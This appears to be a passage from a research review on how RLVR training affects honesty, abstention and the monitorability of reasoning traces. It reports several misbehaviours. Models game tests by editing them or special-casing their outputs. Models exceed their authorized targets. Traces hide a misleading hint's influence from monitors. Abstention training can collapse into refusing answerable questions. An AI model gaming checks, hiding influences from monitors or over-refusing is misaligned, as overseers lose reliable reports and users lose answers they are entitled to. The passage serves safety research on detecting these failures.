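An overseer can also look for shortcuts in individual traces by checking how soon the model settles on its answer. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) forced the model to answer after every step and measured how strongly it favoured one option for the answer's first token. If the model is nearly certain at the start, the later steps probably had little to do with its choice.

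The shortcuts came from three set-ups. In the first, the prompt included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the correct answer. In the second, the model trained on problems with the answer hidden in the prompt, for example as the question number. In the third, the verifier also accepted a wrong answer if it had a certain feature, such as being divisible by 5. A response counted as a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the hint or the faulty verifier.

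In all three cases, confidence tended to rise earlier in the shortcut traces. On mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the method detected shortcuts with F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.91, while GPT-4o scored 0.60 to 0.64 by reading the text. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Zhang and colleagues tuned its threshold on similar examples. The method did worse on code, scoring 0.63 to 0.80. Using another AI to grade the reasoning during training may not solve the problem either. Two leading reward models, which score responses for quality, often accepted shortcut responses because the reasoning looked convincing.

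Zhang and colleagues didn't vary problem difficulty, but difficulty should affect how to interpret a model's early commitment to an answer. On an easy problem, a model may be confident from the first sentence because it knows the answer, so early commitment is suspicious mainly on problems that the model usually fails without help. To tell these cases apart, an overseer would need the model's unaided pass rate on the problem as well as its reasoning trace.

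The method is also unlikely to catch the lucky derivations that Chen and colleagues found. In the volume problem, the model reaches 32 only through its last faulty multiplication, so its confidence would probably rise late, as it does in sound reasoning. Someone would have to check the steps to catch that error.

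## Unanswerable problems and admitting ignorance

A model that can't solve a problem could say so instead of guessing, but ordinary RLVR gives it no reason to. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so even a guess with a 2% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) criticizes RLVR on these grounds.

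A model should admit that it can't solve a problem when the problem has an answer it can't find, or when the problem has no answer, for example because a necessary number is missing. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, argue that a model should report the first case as "beyond my capabilities" and the second as "unsolvable". Pass rates can't distinguish the two cases, since the rate can be zero in either.

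GRPO discourages models from admitting ignorance on problems that have answers. When another rollout in the group is correct, an admission gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer. On problems with no answer, every rollout in a group gets the same reward, so all the advantages are zero. If a model becomes less honest on these problems, it is probably carrying over a habit from answerable ones.

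### The hallucination tax

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured this loss and tried to reverse it by changing the training mix. The researchers started with about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to make some of them unanswerable. The model could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an unrealistic condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question.

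In one original problem, consecutive integers starting with 1 are on a blackboard, someone erases one of them, and the rest average 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. The altered version omits the starting number. A model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. But the integers could also run from 18 to 52 with 21 erased, so the problem has no single answer.

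Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of o3-mini's changes successful. So some of the "unanswerable" training problems were probably answerable, and the model earned a reward for refusing them.

Shi and colleagues trained four models with PPO, replacing 0, 1, 10, 30 or 50% of the problems with unanswerable versions. Every prompt told the model to put "I don't know" in the answer box if it didn't know the answer. The model earned a reward of 1 only for a correct answer to an answerable problem or "I don't know" on an unanswerable one. The table compares 0% with 10%.

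| Model | Refusals, own test set | Refusals, human-written maths | Refusals, factual questions | Accuracy, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

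Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely changed on the mathematics tests, but it learned to refuse when a larger share of its training problems were unanswerable. At 30%, its average refusal rate across the three tests was about 0.9. The right proportion therefore depends on the model, and too high a proportion lowers accuracy on answerable problems. At 50%, average accuracy on those problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama.

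The drop in scores at 10% is harder to judge. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so a drop of eight points is about three problems, although the scores are averages over eight runs. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost ten points on AMC23 but refused unanswerable mathematics problems hardly more often, so excessive caution probably does not explain its loss. On the other four mathematics tests, no model lost more than five points.

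Standard training caused a large relative fall in refusals (the "tax"), but the refusal rate was already low before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the human-written unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards.

### Does a refusal show honesty?

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. Part of their evidence is that training on mathematics carried over to factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But all of those factual questions were unanswerable, and all the answerable tests were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have got a perfect score on them.

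The scoring is also a weak test of honesty. It required an exact match with "I don't know" and ignored the reasons in the trace. A model could get full credit for writing nonsense and then refusing, but none for correctly explaining which number was missing if it didn't use the phrase. However, the models weren't refusing mathematics indiscriminately, since the two Qwen 7B models still solved 85–88% of grade-school problems. They also refused unanswerable problems written by people, so they hadn't just learned to spot o3-mini's wording.

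*Abstain-R1* (2026) comes closer to rewarding refusal for the right reason. On an unanswerable question, a bare "I don't know" earns 0.3, and one that also correctly identifies what is missing earns 1. Refusing an answerable question carries a penalty of 1. This reward checks the explanation the model gives the user, but not whether that explanation is why the model refused.

### Noticing a missing premise and answering anyway

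A model can also recognize in its reasoning trace that a question is flawed and still answer it. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li et al., 2025) tested models on 582 grade-school word problems with a necessary number removed. DeepSeek-R1's average response grew from 1,226 tokens on the original problems to 3,246 on the altered ones, and it declined to answer only 16.5% of the altered problems. GPT-4o, which has no special training in reasoning, wrote about 200 tokens either way and declined 46.9%. But OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1, declined 55.7%.

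In 95.5% of its traces, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question was solvable, on average by the second step. It then reread the question, guessed at what the user meant, and often gave an answer anyway. An overseer reading the trace would therefore have learned much more than one who saw only the answer. However, GPT-4o identified these doubts, and it is hard to know how many were routine hedging without the same measurement on well-posed problems.

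Fan and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning with too little pressure to be brief. Their comparison can't establish this, because the reasoning and non-reasoning models differ in many other ways. A model can also pick up the habit without reinforcement learning. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unanswerable formulas, its responses got longer and it declined to answer less often.

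Newer models still had trouble with harder versions of this task. *Soohak* (2026) includes ill-posed problems in research-level mathematics, and no model it tested recognized more than half of them.

### Impossible tasks

In coding, a model facing an impossible task may cheat rather than guess. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A program could pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate measures cheating. On one set of realistic software repairs, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it.

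Letting the models flag the task for a human and stop reduced cheating without any training. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. But inviting models to admit they can't solve a problem isn't always enough. Every prompt in the hallucination tax study included such an invitation, and the models still rarely refused after standard training.

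OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Comparing two finished models can't show whether the training problems, the reward or something else caused the difference.

*Why do models task game* reports that models that cheat more on agentic tasks also more often invent answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that doesn't exist. The paper treats the correlation as weak evidence of a general tendency, since developers' priorities could influence both behaviors.

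### Paying for abstention on hard problems

For problems that have answers, a developer can score a wrong answer lower than an admission of ignorance. A common scheme, used in the TruthRL method, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability *p* of being right, the average reward for answering is 2*p* − 1, so it should abstain when *p* is below 0.5, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, the threshold becomes λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.75 for a penalty of 3.

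Training a model to abstain can fail badly when the training mix is too hard. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen when the average pass rate is below the threshold at which answering breaks even. Answering everything then loses points on average, so training can push the model to answer less often on all questions, even those it would get right. Once it almost never answers, it has little chance to recover, because the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty both shrink in proportion to a(1 − a), where *a* is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 but only 0.001 when *a* is 0.001.

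They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of factual questions that it usually got right and ones that it usually got wrong. Within ten updates, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 on 500 new questions that it was able to answer. When forced to answer them, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so that signal had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

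The experiment is unusually clean, but the researchers designed the mix to cause a collapse. The model also had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, before any reasoning. One run with a seven-billion-parameter model collapsed too, then recovered after more than 6,000 updates.

GRPO adds to the problem by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with seven wrong answers and one admission, the admission gets an advantage of +2.65 however small the penalty for being wrong. *KARL* (2026) found that groups containing only wrong answers and admissions dominate what the model learns about abstaining, and reports an early collapse into abstention under the 1/0/−1 scheme. Once admissions dominate, the distortion can instead favor answering. A lone answer among seven admissions gets +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, so training favors answering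 whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer chose a penalty meant to require 75%.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A safer design may be to make the model always answer and also state its confidence. Damani and colleagues use the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The squared term is called the Brier score. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if it states 20%, but −0.6 if it states 100%.

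One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. Compared with ordinary RLVR, the study's new reward cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03, with accuracy of 62.1% compared with 63.0% for RLVR. On other datasets the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Both models trained on the same mix of questions, so this is good evidence that the reward matters, although the RLVR model had no training in stating its confidence.

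The reward increases little when a model improves on hard problems. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², where p is its pass rate, so raising the pass rate from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075, compared with 0.05 under ordinary RLVR. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness a weight above 1 for a related reason.

Dropping the reward for correctness would be much worse. A model scored only on calibration can get full marks by giving a useless answer and stating zero confidence. This may explain a result in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). After training with a Brier or logarithmic score, Qwen3-4B abstained on more than 97% of mathematics problems, whether they were easy, medium or hard, compared with about 3% before training.

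### Comparing the reward with the mix

Peng and colleagues varied both the problems and the reward. They used some competition mathematics and puzzles such as mazes, where a program can prove that no solution exists. Models received a reward of 1 for correctly calling a problem unsolvable and, in some runs, a penalty of 0.5 for calling a solvable one unsolvable. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

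| Training | Solvable problems solved | Unsolvable problems detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 38.8% |
| Solvable problems only | 57.7% | 62.6% |
| Solvable and unsolvable problems | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| Solvable and unsolvable problems, with the penalty | 62.6% | 81.5% |

Adding unsolvable problems to the training data raised detection by 22 points, while the penalty lowered it by three. The penalty lowered detection far more when the training data had no unsolvable problems, cutting it from 68.8% to 4.2% in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Without those problems, calling a problem unsolvable could only lose the model points, so it almost stopped doing so.

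Training on solvable problems alone also improved detection in Qwen3-4B, which contradicts the paper's claim that models can't learn detection without unsolvable examples. In Llama3-8B, the same training cut detection from 34.6% to 4.1%. The hallucination tax therefore seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

These experiments can't fully separate the effect of the problem mix from the effect of the reward, because adding unanswerable problems also introduces a reward for refusing. Without that reward, the model would learn nothing about refusing from the same problems.

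In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) offer a rule that combines the two. Suppose the reward is *r* for a correct answer, *b* for "I don't know" and zero for a wrong answer. The model should keep answering if *pr/b* is above 1, where *p* is its accuracy when it answers. They tested the rule on grade-school mathematics with a model whose accuracy was 70%, and on logic and coding tasks with a similar choice between a certain reward and a risky attempt. No run that started above 1 ended in collapse. Some that started slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because training raised *p* in time.

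On one logic task, none of three runs survived at a given reward for "I don't know", but all three survived when the only change was a starting model already trained to make more successful attempts. By this rule, halving the pass rate has the same effect as doubling the reward for "I don't know", so a reward that works for one mix of problems may be wrong for a harder mix, or for the same mix later in training.

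Developers can make the reward for abstaining depend on the model's current pass rate. Peng and colleagues give a larger reward for "beyond my capabilities" when fewer rollouts are correct, but they count refusals as failures, so a model can make a problem look harder by refusing it. *TIAR* avoids this by counting only the attempts to answer. Its reward for abstaining is 1 − 2p, where p is the pass rate among those attempts, so it ranges from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. The model should still switch from abstaining to answering at a pass rate of 50%, as it would with a fixed reward of zero, but the difference in expected reward between the right choice and the wrong one is twice as large.

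## Training difficulty and the monitorability of traces

Most experiments on training difficulty measure accuracy, length or refusals, which give little indication of what an overseer could learn from the traces. Xiong and colleagues measured monitorability directly. They trained copies of one small model on easy, mixed or hard mathematics problems, then put misleading hints in test questions and checked whether a monitor could detect from the traces when a hint had changed an answer. The monitor did much worse on the copy trained on hard problems.

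### Training and testing the copies

All the copies started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already write long traces. Each trained with GRPO for 400 steps, with 128 problems per step, 16 attempts at each problem and a cap of 4,096 tokens per attempt. Each training set had 5,000 problems, so each copy trained on every problem about ten times. The reward depended mostly on the final answer and slightly on format, but never on what the trace revealed.

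Every hint in the test questions pointed to a wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, the prompt contained a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer, grading code that accepted only that answer, or a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system containing it. For mathematics problems without options, GPT-4o-mini generated a wrong answer that a student might reach. This answer then appeared in the prompt in a comment, in a configuration file, or in a statement that the model had bought it on the dark web.

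The monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, received the question, the hint and the model's response, and decided whether the hint had influenced the answer. Its instructions required an explicit mention of the hint, so subtler signs of influence didn't count. Scores from another monitor, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 with the original scores on four of five tests, but only 0.62 on the fifth, a code test.

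The researchers dropped test sets on which the hints had little effect overall. They also excluded every problem on which the hint didn't make the hinted answer more common.

### Scores after easy, mixed and hard training

The table gives g-mean², the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate.

| Training problems | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
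| Easy (8–16 of 16 correct) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Mixed | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Hard (1–8 of 16 correct) | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Training on easy problems and training on a mix of easy and hard ones gave such similar monitorability scores that the difference could be noise. This suggests that a developer can include some hard problems without losing much monitorability, and that larger losses begin when nearly all the problems are hard.

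Mathematics accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the averages are 0.37, 0.35 and 0.25. A monitor that flagged answers by coin toss would score at least 0.25, so a score of 0.06 means the monitor missed nearly all the influenced answers or flagged nearly all the others. It more likely missed the influenced answers, because it could flag only traces that mentioned the hint.

Xiong and colleagues report no repeat runs, so it is unclear how much these scores would vary between runs on the same problems. The hard-trained copy scored lowest in all four domains, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But all four scores come from one training run, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

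### Did hard training do harm?

The copy trained on hard problems may have become less monitorable than the untrained model, or it may not have improved as the other copies did. Xiong and colleagues plot the untrained model's scores without giving the numbers, but they describe training on hard problems as bringing "negligible gains", which suggests that this copy failed to improve rather than got worse.

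A rough estimate is consistent with their view. In their main runs, training on mathematics raised scores on science, code and general questions by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, averaged over two models. The copy trained on mixed problems averaged 0.35 in those three domains, so the untrained model probably scored about 0.24, close to the 0.25 of the copy trained on hard problems. This assumes that the small model gained as much as the average, and the two sets of general questions aren't identical. The estimate also leaves out mathematics, where training on hard problems may have made the model worse.

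The hard-trained copy was also less accurate, averaging 33.0% on the capability tests, while the easy and mixed copies and two others trained with longer token caps all scored between 39.7% and 41.4%. Lower accuracy could explain some of the difference in monitorability, especially on mathematics, where the two tended to rise together in the main runs with this small model. In other domains the correlation was often negative, so accuracy is a weaker explanation there. A fairer comparison would use an earlier checkpoint from the easy run that was no more accurate than the hard-trained copy.

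Low accuracy could also reduce the score through chance. Suppose a hint has no effect, but the model gives the hinted wrong answer in 10% of its attempts. If it makes four attempts with the hint and four without, the hinted answer will be more common with the hint on about 24% of problems. For a more accurate model that gives this wrong answer only 2% of the time, the figure is about 7%. These problems all count towards the score, and a monitor that correctly detects no influence gets zero on them.

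The mathematics hints seem especially prone to this error, because GPT-4o-mini chose wrong answers that come from common mistakes, and a weak model would make some of those mistakes without a hint. The score of 0.06 may therefore understate how much the traces revealed.

### A narrower output distribution

Xiong and colleagues attribute the usual gains in monitorability partly to a narrower output distribution. RLVR concentrates the model's probability on fewer ways of writing a solution, and they suggest that these more regular traces are easier to monitor. They measure the narrowing with entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Checkpoints with lower entropy usually had higher monitorability. For the small model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the correlation between the two was −0.82.

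Monitorability rises mostly early in training, at roughly the same time as entropy falls. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), GRPO cut the entropy of a seven-billion-parameter model from about 0.25 to nearly zero, with a sharp drop in the first 50 steps. This overlap is weak evidence that lower entropy makes traces more monitorable, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated across checkpoints.

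A different measure gives better evidence that regularity helps an overseer. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models of four to eight billion parameters to reason in fewer tokens. They then tested how much a trace helped other models predict the trained model's answer to a related question, such as a diagnosis for a similar patient. Across 15 trained versions, changes in this measure correlated at 0.87 with changes in how consistently the model answered the same question. A model that answers inconsistently is hard to predict however good its traces are. The result supports the idea that regularity helps an overseer, but predicting answers is a different task from detecting a hint.

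Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model rarely finds a correct solution to hard problems, so training on them can't narrow the distribution. They give no entropy figures for the hard-trained copy, and this explanation doesn't fit their difficulty labels. At a pass rate of 1 in 16, the lowest in the hard set, a group of 16 attempts contains both correct and wrong answers 64% of the time. The same is true of easy problems with a pass rate of 15 in 16, while those with 16 in 16 would rarely give the model anything to learn from. By these labels, the hard problems should have provided at least as much to learn from as the easy ones.

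The token cap may resolve the conflict. The researchers took the pass rates from statistics published with the problems. If those statistics came from attempts longer than the cap of 4,096 tokens, the true pass rates during training were lower. In Fatemi and colleagues' tests, this model's correct answers to AIME problems averaged well over that length, so many of its solutions to hard problems probably didn't fit under the cap. The experiment would then be evidence about training on problems that a model almost never solves, and weaker evidence about problems that it solves a quarter of the time.

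Cut-off attempts might also miss the format bonus. In a group with no correct answers, GRPO could then reinforce the attempts that finished with a wrong answer. Lucky successes are another possible cause, since correct answers to hard problems more often come from bad reasoning. Reinforcing them could weaken the connection between the trace and the answer. Checking these explanations would require the pass rates and rewards from the training run.

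### A warning from the attention results

A high monitorability score doesn't guarantee that the model used its trace to reach the answer. Xiong and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The more monitorable checkpoints attended more to the prompt when generating both the trace and the answer, but tended to attend less to the trace when generating the answer.

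This is a problem because the hint is in the prompt. A model that relies heavily on the prompt may be more likely to mention the hint, and therefore score well, even if its answer comes straight from the prompt and the trace is a rationalization. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe this as a shortcut from prompt to answer. They argue that in a faithful trace, the information that determines the answer should pass through the reasoning, so that changing the reasoning would change the answer.

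Jia and colleagues' own measurements conflict with the attention results. On science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B's answers were also less sensitive to the prompt and more sensitive to the trace. The studies may disagree because Jia and colleagues compared two different models and estimated how much a small change to each token would affect the answer, which is closer to measuring influence than attention is.

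Trace length may also explain part of the attention pattern. A token's attention weights over all earlier tokens sum to one, and the measure sums the weights on every token in the trace. A shorter trace would therefore tend to get a smaller share of the attention and leave more for the prompt, even if the model used the trace in the same way.

As a further check, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and tested whether the answer changed to match. Qwen3-4B checkpoints with high monitorability usually did well on this test too. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two measures agreed on competition mathematics but less reliably on general questions. A larger model had written the mathematics traces, so the agreement there doesn't show that the small model relied on its own reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*,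 which studies Qwen2.5 models, gives a similar warning about RLVR in general.

### Early gains and the later plateau

In their main experiments, Xiong and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-4B for 800 steps on different subjects. The table shows changes in g-mean² on science, code and general questions, averaged over both models.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
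|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| All | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The method exaggerates the plateau because it takes the early gain from the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps. That checkpoint's score may partly reflect luck, yet later checkpoints must beat it to show any further gain. The gains also weren't universal, since Qwen3-4B became slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code after training on science.

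OpenAI found a similar pattern in two of its large reinforcement learning runs, where monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. It concludes that training at this scale doesn't materially reduce monitorability, but notes that it has only two runs and that much larger ones might reduce it. OpenAI didn't test the effect of problem difficulty in either run, so easy and hard problems could have had different effects that don't show in the overall result.

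The difficulty comparison ended after 400 steps. If the model learns more slowly from hard problems, the hard-trained copy may not have been as far through the early rise by then, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. Scores from throughout all three runs would help show whether the gap was a delay or a lasting difference.

### Adding instruction-following data

Besides problem difficulty, whether the training data includes instruction-following problems also matters. These problems require the model to meet conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The table gives each model's highest average g-mean² with and without them in the training data.

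| Training data | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All four together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Mathematics, code and science, then instruction following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

Adding instruction-following problems to the mix raised the peak by 0.08 to 0.09. Adding them as a separate stage raised it by 0.10 to 0.15, but that version trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800. Training on instruction-following problems alone worked less well. In the small model, it gave the lowest peak of the four and substantially reduced accuracy on other tasks.

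Skill at following instructions doesn't seem to make a model more monitorable. Among models that hadn't trained on instruction-following data, the better instruction followers were no more monitorable, and sometimes less so. Xiong and colleagues think that learning to satisfy strict constraints makes the reasoning and the answer more consistent with each other. A simpler possibility is that instruction-following training teaches the model to address everything in the prompt, including the hint. That would improve scores on hint tests without making the model more likely to reveal misbehaviour that doesn't stem from the prompt.

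### Longer caps in training and longer reasoning at test time

Xiong and colleagues also trained the small model on the mixed set with three token caps. The 4,096-token run is the same as the mixed run in the difficulty comparison.

| Token cap in training | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
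| 8,192 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Accuracy was slightly higher with the longer caps, so lower accuracy can't explain the drop in monitorability. More than half of the drop between the shortest and longest caps comes from code. The researchers suggest that a longer cap encourages diffuse or redundant reasoning, which is harder to monitor. But a longer cap also lets hard problems with long solutions begin to earn rewards and contribute more to training, which changes the effective difficulty mix. The comparison can't separate these two effects.

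This result and OpenAI's finding that models are more monitorable when they reason for longer can both be true, because the two studies changed different things. Xiong and colleagues varied the training cap, which determines which attempts can earn a reward and so changes the model's weights and writing habits. They then tested all three copies with the same limit of 8,192 tokens. OpenAI varied how much reasoning effort finished models used on a question, which leaves the weights unchanged. A tight training cap could teach a model to mention the important influences in compact traces, and that same model could still reveal more when allowed to reason for longer.

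OpenAI also found that a smaller model using more reasoning effort can roughly match a larger one using less, while being easier to monitor. This takes extra computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". When OpenAI asked follow-up questions after the model had answered, such as whether it had used a hint, the new reasoning usually made monitoring more accurate, especially if the original reasoning effort was low.

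Lewis-Lim and colleagues provide a stronger test of shortening traces through training. They compared each trained model with its untrained version, using Guan and colleagues' method for filtering out chance effects. Their ways of shortening traces included a hard token cap, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for answers that were shorter than other attempts at the same problem. On questions where the prompt revealed what the user wanted to hear, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting model, although some traces were up to 70% shorter.

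Heavy shortening lowered scores more on medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a wrong diagnosis. Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with a target of 512 tokens, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. These results don't support a general rule that shorter training limits make traces more monitorable. The 1.5-billion-parameter model may have gained from the tighter cap because it had more useless text to remove, or the gain may have been partly noise.

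The size of the loss depended on how much shorter the traces were than the starting model's, rather than on their length in tokens. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with a hard cap, but scored 0.49 to Qwen3-8B's 0.83. A trace length that works for one model may therefore be too short for another.

The compressed traces hid the cue's influence in two ways. With the 512-token target, the share of Qwen3-8B's cued answers whose traces appeared to ignore the cue rose from 6% to 40%. For Qwen3-4B, the share whose traces mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on medical grounds rose from 11% to 37%. Searching traces for mentions of a cue would therefore miss many of the answers it influenced.

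## Whether traces reveal more on easy or on hard tasks

How much a trace reveals also depends on how hard the question is, whatever problems the model trained on. The evidence seems contradictory. Some studies find that traces are more genuine on hard questions, because the model works out its answer as it writes. Others find that on hard questions a model is less likely to mention a misleading hint that changed its answer.

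### Performative reasoning on easy questions

Performative reasoning is text that reads as deliberation although the model has already settled on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for it in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut each trace at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the answer from the model's internal activations.
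- A forced answer made the model choose immediately.
- A text monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read the partial trace and reported which answer the model had committed to, if any.

If the probe or the forced answer predicts the final choice well before the monitor can, the model has an answer that its text doesn't yet show.

The study used two multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. The table shows the difference between how fast the monitor improved as the trace progressed and how fast the other two methods did. A difference near zero suggests genuine reasoning.

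| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

GPT-OSS's score on the hard test was still about half its score on the easy one, so hard questions reduced performative reasoning much less in that model. The score also compares how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy improve, not how accurate they are. If the probe's accuracy rose from 40% to 90% over a trace and the monitor's rose from 20% to 70%, the score would be zero, even though the monitor was 20 points behind throughout.

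Difficulty may not cause the difference either, because MMLU questions mostly require recall, while GPQA-Diamond questions require several steps of reasoning. A model might write as much performative text for a question about an obscure fact as for one about a familiar fact.

Comparing model sizes helps a little, because the questions stay the same. On MMLU, the probe could decode the full R1's answer early in the trace. On a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. This fits the idea that difficulty matters, since the same questions are harder for the smaller model. But the smaller model has probably also learned fewer of the facts, and the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave very similar results.

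Individual traces show both kinds of reasoning. One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's final answer with more than 90% confidence from the first step, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Another question asks for the output of a Python 3 command. The probe at first favoured the Python 2 answer. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and the written answer and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

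R1's MMLU responses showed signs of hesitation, such as backtracking, about twice as often per step when the probe was not highly confident throughout (0.045 compared with 0.020). Boppana and colleagues say such signs occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in belief, but these figures don't support a claim that strong. An overseer can treat written hesitation as some evidence of real doubt, but not as proof.

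Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than difficulty, but their tests left out the questions where performative text should be most common.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, checked at each step whether the model's internal state already favoured the correct answer and whether the text had stated it. Across nine models and seven tests, the two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy most (a correlation of −0.42). If needing the trace made it more genuine, we would expect the opposite. But much of this correlation came from one set of planning puzzles, and a rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was only −0.25 and not statistically significant. The measure also seems unreliable, because agreement varied more between model sizes than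 their reasoning plausibly could. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it was 90% for Qwen2.5-7B, 19% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 90% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

### The necessity argument

The main theoretical reason to expect genuine traces on hard tasks is that a Transformer needs its trace as working memory for long calculations, as Korbak and colleagues point out. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this argument precise. A Transformer produces each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers, and results from the upper layers can get back to the lower layers only as written tokens. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations it can carry out without writing anything down. For any calculation that needs a longer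 chain, the model must write down intermediate results.

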